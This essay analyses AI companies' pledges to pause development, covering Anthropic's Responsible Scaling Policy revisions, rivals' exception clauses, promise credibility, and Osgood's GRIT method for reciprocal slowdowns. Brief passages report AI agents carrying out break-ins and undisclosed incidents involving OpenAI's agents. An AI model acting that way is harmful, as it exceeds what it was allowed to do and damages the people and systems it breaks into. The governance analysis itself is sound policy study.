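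Now that the company is publicly traded, a false statement would also be a legal risk. American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors with falsehoods or half-truths about facts that matter to them. If the November run never existed, shareholders could use internal plans and chip bookings as evidence in court. They would have to show that the company knew its statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money as a result.

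The law protects the public less well against a delay that is real but costs little. Courts usually find phrases such as "a higher standard of safety" too vague to support a lawsuit, and they give companies more leeway on forecasts than on statements about the past. Shareholders may also have little interest in suing over a delay that turned out shorter than Anthropic claimed, because faster progress would probably help the share price.

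Staff might expose a false claim sooner than a court would. Jacob Young, another commenter, expected somebody to blow the whistle if Anthropic used the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead. Many people would have to know the truth, including those who schedule the chips and those who prepare the training data. Jacob Coxon's public resignation in September showed that a researcher at the company was willing to criticise it openly.

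However, exposure isn't certain, and it can be slow. WYSO reports that independent researchers found further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which the researchers say the company had known about and kept quiet. Employees also can't easily reveal a training schedule without giving away trade secrets, and those who own shares have a financial reason to stay silent.

A commenter called Afterimage thought Anthropic would not fake a pause now, because it would gain very little and lose the trust it had earned. The commenter would worry more about a fake pause in the last months before superintelligence, when a few weeks might decide the race. If that is right, a genuine delay in 2026 is only limited evidence of what the company would do when slowing down mattered most.

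Anyone who thinks the delay is false also has to explain why Anthropic gave a starting month, a new month and a minimum length, when it could have praised caution in general terms that nobody could disprove. Anthropic probably did move a planned training run, but how much this slows the company is much less certain. An evaluator with access to the original plans could compare them with Anthropic's chip use during the delay and publish the result. METR already has staff inside Anthropic who would be well placed to do this.

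## Why pledges to stop alone were weakened

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its best-known pledge, which was to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had by then written exceptions into their own policies for cases where rivals are less careful. In November 2026, no promise required Anthropic to postpone its next model.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

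The earliest and most sweeping pledge of this kind is in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018. OpenAI worried that the last stage before artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be that the project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

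OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough for the clause to apply. Because the clause covers only projects that would build AGI first, OpenAI can also argue that it is just as close. Any of the leading companies could say that when they are a few months apart. OpenAI has apparently never invoked the clause. In 2018 it was a nonprofit with no product to sell, but by late 2026 invoking the clause would have meant asking investors who valued it at more than a trillion dollars to help a competitor win.

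### How Anthropic's first policy would have forced a pause

Anthropic's RSP of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could, for example, give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Each level required its own safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. If a model reached a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop scaling up, delay the release, or both.

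The company planned to test its models at least every three months, and whenever their effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It wanted the tests to reveal warning signs while a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level. If a model showed none, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test without the model becoming dangerous.

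This was hard to carry out. In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed margin and extended the interval to six months.

Anthropic had left the rules for ASL-4 and above largely blank, but had promised to define each level before it built models at the level below. It withdrew that promise in March 2025. In May, it switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

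The exception for rivals in Anthropic's pledge to stop alone widened over the same period. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the American government to regulate.

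### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer implies that the company will pause whenever it can't keep risks acceptably low. It also no longer specifies required safeguards two levels ahead. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, but turned many of the stronger ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry and said "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

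The table shows the division for each of the four dangers in the policy.

| What a model could do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that users and thieves won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
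| Help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses, and warn policymakers about specific threats | Make the same argument, even for well-funded attackers |
| Sabotage organisations that rely on it | Publish its abilities, how the company monitors it and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that it won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
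| Automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams | Do ambitious security research, log and analyse AI development, test alignment and publish the results | Make a strong argument that covers users backed by leading states, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

The two columns differ most in the last row, where Anthropic promises to do certain work but recommends that a developer be required to show that the danger is under control.

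GovAI describes the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more openness. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it does not treat as binding. If it decides that AI is imposing a high risk on the world, it may still continue, partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, but it must then compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must approve the report. GovAI doubts that a report admitting unacceptable risk would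 alarm people as much as a pause would.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Two promises to delay remain in an appendix on competitors. Both apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". In February, that meant models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then has to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose its lead is five months and it considers anything under two months insignificant. It would delay up to three months and could then go ahead without that argument.

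The second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match their overall level of protection and delay until it does. The promise doesn't apply if even one of these competitors can't make that argument. Under a third clause, if a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

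Neither promise covers the case where several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic's argument against stopping alone is mainly about that case, and the leading American developers are close together now.

If every developer adopted the second promise, it would help them stay careful once they all were, but it wouldn't require any of them to become careful if they were all careless. Karnofsky has described these clauses as a signal of the company's intentions rather than a serious attempt to solve the coordination problem.

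Later versions did not change the two promises but did change the text around them. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other cases and would "strongly consider" doing so. It described this as a clarification. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, made a more important change. It redefined "highly capable", which changed when the promises begin to apply.

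A model now counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the pace means it grows 81-fold (9 × 9), which is two years of normal progress in one. The threshold is not crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes.

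METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled in a year isn't directly comparable to this threshold, though it sounds close. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy covers AI capabilities as a whole and compares their progress with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the threshold has been met.

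### Clauses about rivals at other companies

Google DeepMind published a similar reservation a year before Anthropic's rewrite. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also allows weaker safeguards if a rival develops or releases a highly dangerous model without comparable protection, but sets stricter conditions.

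| Policy | What a rival has to do | What the developer may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Scale so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions | Consult government authorities, and explain the decision publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk, and press the American government to regulate |
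| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt the recommended ones | None comparable |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a model rated High or Critical without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards against that danger | Confirm the facts rigorously, add no meaningful risk, admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
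| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing | Go ahead without the recommended safeguards, unless one of its promises to delay applies | Publish Risk Reports, with special approval if it relies on rivals' risks to justify going ahead |

OpenAI's last condition sets a minimum level of protection, but that minimum depends on how weak the careless rival's protection is. If OpenAI's protection rates 7 out of 10 and the rival's rates 3, OpenAI could drop to 4, as long as it could show that the drop added no meaningful risk. That may be easy to argue if attackers can already use the rival's model.

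Meta reached a similar result without an explicit clause about rivals. In February 2025 it promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. But it counted a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already offers the same help, Meta's model does not uniquely enable the attack, so the promise to stop no longer applies.

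### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. He said unilateral commitments didn't make sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", and denied that the company had made a U-turn.

Karnofsky's defence goes further, since he thinks a unilateral commitment to pause was never a good idea. He argues that nobody in 2023 knew enough to write rules that would still make sense years later, and that a company following a bad rule may give up a lot for very little safety. He also thinks rules work best when they set difficult but achievable targets. The ASL-3 rules led many teams at Anthropic to work together on blocking misuse, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. The rules for later levels required protection that he saw no way to build in time.

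Critics mostly accept that Anthropic should not follow a bad rule, but they complain that it benefited from a promise it was never likely to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says he was explaining what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change.

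Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, said Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the first policy and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as much firmer than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgement. He thought the policy had helped with recruitment, but that the widespread belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward had helped more. He disagreed about regulation, because he thought voluntary rules had been a way to show lawmakers what could work.

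The policy's text always allowed Anthropic to revise it, and Karnofsky has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. But Thomas works for the company and had little to gain from conceding the point. People clearly believed the promise was firmer than the text, and Anthropic did little to correct them. It is much harder to establish how many would have chosen a different job or backed a different law had they known this.

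Breaking a promise also makes later ones less credible. Suppose a reliable company keeps 90 per cent of its costly promises and an unreliable one keeps 20 per cent. If outsiders think there is a 60 per cent chance that a company is reliable, they expect a 62 per cent chance that it will keep its next promise. If it breaks that promise, the chance that it is reliable falls to 16 per cent, and the chance that it will keep the following one falls to 31 per cent. If outsiders think AI companies are much alike, they will trust its competitors less as well.

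This matters for any joint slowdown, because a developer that will stop only if others do has to believe their pledges. thezvi thinks Anthropic has made coordination harder, both among laboratories and with governments. He still prefers an open withdrawal to a silent breach later, as does GovAI. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added their exceptions a year earlier, so Anthropic's rewrite can't have caused them.

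Some of the damage lasted until at least November, when Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. By then, the policy was one of several grievances.

### What made the pledge hard to keep

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason, but acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a careless rival forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, had "not yet arisen". It was acting on a forecast that other leaders shared. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. But Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, so competition alone doesn't explain why it changed its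 mind.

Stopping became more expensive as AI companies' revenue grew. If a three-month pause costs a company a quarter of its annual revenue from its models, it loses $25 million when that revenue is $100 million and $5 billion when it is $20 billion. A company might well accept a $25 million loss to avoid the embarrassment of breaking a promise, but not a $5 billion loss.

There is little evidence that investors asked for the change. Anthropic listed its shares only nine months later, when Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described the company as under pressure to satisfy Wall Street while keeping its safety values. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it plausible that the old pledge had helped attract safety-minded investors, though he could not confirm it. If so, some investors lost something they had paid for. Thomas declined to discuss fundraising.

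The evidence about government is stronger. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it said it had originally hoped that dangerous capabilities would alarm the world by the time they appeared, and that governments would then help with safeguards no company could build alone. Instead, it found "an anti-regulatory political climate" in which competitiveness and growth came first. The company's dispute with the Pentagon, which was under way when the new policy came out, did not cause the change. Karnofsky had been pushing for it since February 2025, and staff had seen drafts at least three months before publication.

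Critics think Anthropic contributed to the climate it complained about. thezvi points out that its leaders had rarely said in public that the world needed to slow down. GovAI argues that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

It also turned out to be very hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time it ended. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and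 more subjective than it would like.

Finally, Anthropic had promised safeguards before anyone knew how to build them. It could meet the ASL-3 rules because it had written them in detail for fairly near-term dangers. The higher ASL levels seemed to require protection against the best-equipped governments. RAND, an American research organisation, describes the top level of its five-level scale for securing model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

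These pressures weakened the pledge mostly in combination. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to develop and the company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. Pausing until the safeguard is ready delays the frontier by three months and leaves the company 33 months behind. The company could wait if it had no rivals, or pause briefly despite them if the safeguard were nearly finished. Facing both problems at once made the pledge much harder to keep. Because the thresholds were vague, Anthropic could put off the decision but had no clear evidence with which to persuade others.

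### Designs that might hold

Anthropic has kept some of its narrower promises. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so, and it had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it had compared with the outsiders' results from April to September.

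That is progress, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and meeting it did not require the company to slow down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that another of the company's goals is to propose policies on how fast AI research should proceed. Publishing a proposal is much easier than following one, so narrow promises may hold mainly because they are easy to keep.

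Outside enforcement could support more demanding promises, depending on what the law enforces. California's SB 53 makes large developers follow their own published frameworks, but lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and explain why. A company that expects a rule to become inconvenient can therefore remove it in advance, or never write it. The European Union's code of practice goes further, because companies that sign its safety chapter agree to proceed only if they find a model's risks acceptable. That is close to the commitment Anthropic dropped, though each signatory still makes the first judgement about its own models. Mathur reports that the legislation Amodei proposed in November would give that decision to regulators and have government agencies or licensed outside organisations carry out the tests.

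Karnofsky believes lawmakers prefer to require what companies already do. If so, thezvi thinks that is a reason to keep strict voluntary commitments, because lawmakers can't copy a commitment that no company has made.

A company could also make its own rules harder to change. Anthropic's board can approve a weaker policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company can publish it on the day it takes effect. The company could instead let the Trust veto such changes, or delay them for six months. A delay would give other developers time to adjust before a promise disappeared, and would keep the company from dropping one in a hurry just after a competitor's launch.

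A conditional commitment deals with competition more directly, but it can fail to apply. The one in Anthropic's appendix depends on "strong evidence" about every competitor's private safety work, which a company is unlikely to have. A more useful version would name the competitors, choose an action that outsiders can observe, such as stopping training runs above a certain size, and let an evaluator decide whether they had complied. Even then, companies may not admit to one another how dangerous they think their models are. OpenAI's Charter was also weak because OpenAI alone would judge whether its rival deserved help.

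### Pausing without a pledge

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, although neither had promised to do so in the circumstances that arose. This is evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act on danger without binding itself in advance. The flexible policy may even have helped, because a company that paused only when its written thresholds required it might have carried on. The four dangers in version 3.0 did not include a model's ability to hack, but Anthropic withheld Mythos two months later because of that ability, and break-ins by AI agents led to the summer pauses.

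The November delay also resembles the promise Anthropic had dropped, because the company made training wait for a safety standard. The main difference is that Anthropic announced the standard and the delay together and published no test that outsiders could apply. The company can also decide in January that it has done enough.

Anthropic might still have paused earlier or for longer if it had kept its old pledge, which could have required a wait much longer than six weeks. thezvi wrote in April that he would publicly admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. He did not say how long or how costly the pause would have to be. Amodei calls the recent delays costly, but the company kept selling its best models throughout.

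The loss of the pledge matters more to rivals than the pauses that followed. A developer deciding in October whether to slow down could not have counted on Anthropic to do the same, because Anthropic announced its delay only at the end of November. Under a credible pledge, that developer would have known months in advance which test result would make Anthropic stop, and could have planned its own pause accordingly.

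## Small announced steps that invite a response

A developer that won't promise a long pause can still show its rivals how it intends to behave. It can announce a small step, take it on the stated date, let outsiders check it, and offer to do more if rivals respond. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, developed such a method for the Cold War in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it "an arms race in reverse" and named it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT).

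*Unilateral Initiatives* quotes a passage pointing out that no treaty created the nuclear arms race. Each government decided for itself to add weapons, and its rival reacted. Osgood hoped that reductions could spread in the same way. The AI race also grew out of separate decisions, such as OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT and Google's hurried response.

### Osgood's rules

Summaries of GRIT differ slightly in how they divide up the rules, but the main ones are these:

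1. Announce the series. The initiator says publicly that it wants to reduce tension and describes each step before taking it, so that the rival is less likely to mistake the step for weakness or a trick.
2. Carry out each step on schedule, whether or not the rival has replied. Keeping to a date builds a record that the rival can compare with the announcement.
3. Invite a response without requiring one or dictating its form. The rival can then choose something it is able to do.
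4. Make each step easy to check. A rival that already distrusts the initiator will discount anything it has to take on faith.
5. Continue for a while without an answer, because the rival may need time to decide whether the steps are genuine.
6. Keep enough strength to retaliate. If the rival exploits a step, the initiator responds firmly but no more than the offence requires, and then returns to the plan.
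7. Enlarge the steps if the rival answers them, and keep them small if it doesn't.

Osgood also wanted the steps to vary in kind and place. In the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, Matthew Bunn explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

### How GRIT differs from tit for tat

Tit for tat is a simpler rule in which a player cooperates first, then copies whatever the other player did last. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. But it can't end a race that has already begun, because two developers that copy each other's racing will go on racing. If one slows for a single round, they will then take turns, each slowing as the other speeds up.

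Under GRIT, a developer keeps slowing for longer without a response. Suppose two developers play ten rounds, and each earns 3 in a round where both slow and 1 in a round where both race. A developer that slows alone earns 0. If both race throughout, each earns 10. Now suppose one developer, the initiator, slows first and goes back to racing if its rival hasn't followed after three rounds. If the rival plays tit for tat, it slows from the second round and the initiator earns 27. If the rival always races, the initiator earns 7. The attempt is worth making if the chance that the rival will follow is above 15 per cent, assuming that neither developer goes back to racing near the end. If the steps are a tenth of the size, the initiator loses 0.3 instead of 3 over three unanswered rounds.

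The rule about enlarging the steps keeps an exchange from dying out. Suppose developer A postpones a training run by six weeks, developer B responds with a three-week delay, and each later delay is half as long as the one before. A's delays will never add up to more than eight weeks, or B's to more than four. If each delay is instead nine tenths as long as the one before, the totals approach about 32 weeks for A and 28 for B.

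### Lindskold's experiments

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested parts of GRIT with volunteers who played a prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. In one experiment, 48 women and 48 men played three blocks of rounds. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first block. In the second, it either continued to do so or announced a conciliatory plan and carried it out, with some retaliation. In the third, it always cooperated.

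Some volunteers chose before the opponent in each round, some after and some at the same time. Those who chose after the opponent could exploit a cooperative move without risk. Lindskold predicted that GRIT would produce more cooperation in all three cases, and the results supported him. However, the conciliatory opponent probably also cooperated more often in the middle block, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the announcements.

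Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, studied the rule about measured retaliation. Sixty women first threatened a simulated opponent with a ten-point penalty if it did not cooperate. When they imposed the penalty, the opponent retaliated with 0, 5, 10 or 20 points. It then began sending honest promises to cooperate. In the first block of rounds after that, women who had faced an equal retaliation of 10 points cooperated more than those who had faced 5 or 20.

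In other experiments by Lindskold's group, GRIT usually produced more cooperation than tit for tat. In a 1978 review, Lindskold also found laboratory support for announcing intentions, repeating conciliatory acts and keeping power roughly equal.

These experiments show that people can respond to an announced change of behaviour from someone they have been in conflict with. But the volunteers lost only points if they trusted the wrong opponent, and each could change course at once. A company has to persuade its investors and staff first, and its rivals may doubt it can.

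### Kennedy's initiatives in 1963

President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, he said the two sides had "a mutually deep interest in a just and genuine peace", as the US State Department's *328. Editorial Note* records. He announced that talks on a nuclear test ban would soon begin in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

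The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called the months that followed "the Kennedy experiment" and read them as a test of the idea behind GRIT.

| Date | American step | Soviet step |
|---|---|---|
| June 1963 | Kennedy gives the speech and makes the promise on testing | Newspapers print the speech in full, and the government stops jamming the Voice of America |
| June 1963 | Drops its objection to full status for Hungary's delegation at the United Nations | Drops its objection to UN observers in Yemen and says it will stop producing strategic bombers |
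| 20 June 1963 | Agrees to a hotline between the two governments | Agrees to the hotline |
| 5 August 1963 | Signs a treaty with Britain and the Soviet Union that bans all nuclear tests except those underground | Signs the treaty |
| October 1963 | Approves wheat sales to the Soviet Union | Supports a UN resolution, along with the United States, against nuclear weapons in orbit |

Over the following months the two governments also announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons. They did not negotiate any of these cuts in detail, according to Russia Matters. But by the autumn of 1963 the exchange had begun to slow. Etzioni thought that the administration feared public hopes were too high and that allies, especially West Germany, were uneasy. Kennedy was killed that November.

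One objection is that some of these steps were under way before the speech. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev must have agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy could announce them, and his government had accepted the idea of a hotline in April. Governments had been discussing limits on testing for years. Goodby describes earlier proposals to suspend atmospheric tests while the two sides worked out how to verify a wider ban.

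Kennedy's promise on testing also required little sacrifice, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and had no pressing need for another.

The Soviet Union had its own reason to improve relations with Washington. Its alliance with China was breaking down, and Chinese and Soviet delegations were quarrelling in Moscow in the same month as the test ban talks. Many historians think that Kennedy pursued the treaty partly to deepen this split, though Wang (2020) disputes that it was his main concern.

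Others doubt that the exchange achieved much. An essay in The New York Review of Books calls the test ban the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion". Both countries moved their tests underground and carried out more after the treaty than before. But the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout.

The case is therefore much better evidence that enemies can exchange unnegotiated steps than that Kennedy's speech caused this exchange. The end of the jamming and the concession over Yemen fit Etzioni's account best, since they came within days and no negotiation required them. They were also among the smallest steps. Larger ones, such as the treaty, needed formal talks as well.

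### What a step tells a rival

A rival has to judge whether a small step is sincere. A costly signal is evidence of sincerity because an insincere party would be unwilling to accept the losses it involves. James Fearon, a political scientist, distinguished two kinds in 1997. One is sinking costs, as when a government mobilises troops and can't recover the expense whatever happens next. The other is tying hands, as when a government makes a public promise and would damage its reputation by breaking it.

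*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) added instalment costs, which the sender has to keep incurring, and reducible costs, which it incurs at once but may partly recover. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples include public promises to test models (tied hands), investment in test facilities (sunk costs), continuing verification of AI systems (instalment costs) and research into more interpretable models (reducible costs). Interpretability research may also improve the developer's products, so a rival can't tell how much the developer is giving up.

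Bayes' rule shows how much a step should change a rival's mind. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer is sincere about slowing down. Sincere developers take a certain step 80 per cent of the time, and insincere ones take it 20 per cent of the time. Once the developer takes the step, the rival's belief rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63 per cent.

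Now suppose the step requires less sacrifice, so that 90 per cent of sincere developers and 60 per cent of insincere ones take it. The rival's belief that the developer is sincere then rises only to 0.27 ÷ 0.69, or about 39 per cent. If the rival must be more than half sure before it slows down, only the step requiring more sacrifice will persuade it.

Three small steps would raise the rival's belief to 59 per cent if each gave independent evidence. But a developer that took the first step because it was good publicity will probably take the next two for the same reason, so the rival would learn almost nothing from them. A series of small steps builds trust only if each requires something of the developer that the earlier ones did not. This is another reason to enlarge and vary the steps.

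A step that nobody can check also persuades less. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily a developer can send a signal without doing what it implies. In the first example, suppose half of the insincere developers that don't take the step say they did. Then 60 per cent of insincere developers appear to have taken it, and the rival's belief rises only to 36 per cent.

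### How large the first step should be

Osgood's small, safe steps seem to conflict with the need for a signal to involve a real sacrifice. Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, published a model in 2000 that helps reconcile the two. In the model, two states are each unsure whether the other is trustworthy, meaning that it would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it. They play two rounds, and the first carries only part of the total stakes. If that part is large enough, an untrustworthy state does better by cheating at once than by pretending to be trustworthy. Cooperating in the first round therefore proves that a state can be trusted with the rest of the stakes.

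The same structure fits two AI developers with the earlier payoffs of 4 for racing while the rival slows, 3 if both slow, 1 if both race and 0 for slowing alone. A developer that takes the risk of catastrophe seriously again subtracts 2 from each except the 3. If each developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other takes the risk seriously, a new calculation from these payoffs puts the first round's share of the stakes at between 47 and 75 per cent. With a smaller share, a developer that ignores the risk will slow in the first round to look as if it cares. With a larger one, even a developer that does care won't risk slowing in the first round.

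If the chance is only 10 per cent, the range falls to between 23 and 33 per cent. A pretender is then less likely to find a trusting partner to exploit later, so a smaller sacrifice is enough to deter it. This supports Osgood's advice to begin with smaller steps when trust is low and enlarge them as it grows. It also implies that a token step is not enough, since even 23 per cent of everything at stake is a large sacrifice.

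The power a country could gain by winning an AI race makes it harder to signal restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial compared with what a country could gain later, so a country with aggressive plans can make the sacrifice and wait. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A country's intentions may also change once great power is within reach, which they call the type shift problem.

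Both problems apply to companies. A developer that expects to win a market worth trillions of dollars would lose little by giving up a few weeks in 2026, and its next chief executive may be less cautious than the current one. Early steps are more reassuring if they also set up controls, such as outside evaluators, that would make it harder for a developer to abandon the slowdown just before a decisive breakthrough.

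### Steps an AI developer could take

The most useful steps for GRIT are visible to outsiders, and the developer can stop them if rivals take advantage. A release delay is easy to see, but outsiders learn little from it about research inside the company. CSET described Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude as a signal based on instalment costs, though few outsiders knew of the decision at the time.

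| Step | Who could check it | How the developer could reverse it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators lasting access | The evaluators, if they may publish freely | End the access, which would be noticed | Risk to trade secrets |
| Publish a standard measure of capability | An evaluator that repeats the measurement | Stop publishing | Rivals learn how far ahead or behind they are |
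| Wait before using a new model for research | An evaluator that can see records of internal use | Skip the wait for the next model | Some days of faster research |
| Keep a fixed share of chips out of frontier training | An evaluator that can see how the company schedules its chips | Return the chips to training | Slower or smaller training runs |
| Postpone a large training run | An evaluator that has seen the original plan | Start the run | Weeks of the company's lead |

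Bringing in evaluators should be an early step, because most of the other steps depend on them. Evaluators can also pass information between companies. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer should pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers should then pause work on similar models. They could learn of the failure from an auditor that works for several developers and has a contractual right to tell the rest. METR, which already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, could do this.

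Their scheme leaves open which models count as "similar", so a rival could claim that its own model is different and carry on. They also advise developers to plan other uses for chips that a pause would leave idle. Developers would then lose less by pausing, which makes a pause easier to sustain but also a weaker signal, because an insincere developer would lose less too.

Osgood's rule about keeping enough strength to retaliate is the hardest to apply. In 1963 the United States could make small concessions and still destroy the Soviet Union if attacked. A frontier developer can retaliate against a rival that exploits a pause only by resuming the paused work, and the rival may not care if the developer has already lost its lead. Each step therefore has to be short compared with the lead. A company that is three months ahead can risk an unanswered delay of two weeks more safely than a delay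 of ten weeks.

Lindskold's experiment on retaliation suggests that the developer should retaliate only by resuming what it had stopped. If it also cut its safety testing to punish the rival, it would add to the danger it was trying to reduce.

Publicly inviting a rival to slow down carries a legal risk that a silent pause does not. In 2006 America's Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, of inviting its only rival to collude. Valassis had told analysts on a conference call that it would end a price war if the rival did the same, and it settled the case. An AI developer could argue that it was trying to prevent accidents, not raise prices, but an offer to slow down if a named competitor does so might still draw FTC scrutiny. Companies can reduce this risk by asking rivals for safety measures, such as access for evaluators, and leaving limits on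 output to governments.

### More than two rivals

Osgood wrote about two superpowers, but three developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are close together at the frontier. Rivals can also start with different beliefs. The expensive step raises one rival's belief from 30 to 63 per cent but another's only from 10 to 31 per cent. If each needs to be more than half sure before slowing down, only the first will do so.

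The initiator then can't retaliate against the rival that kept going without also letting down the one that responded, because resuming training would deprive both of the benefit of its restraint. If it doesn't resume, the rival that ignored the invitation gains on both competitors, and the one that responded may regret doing so.

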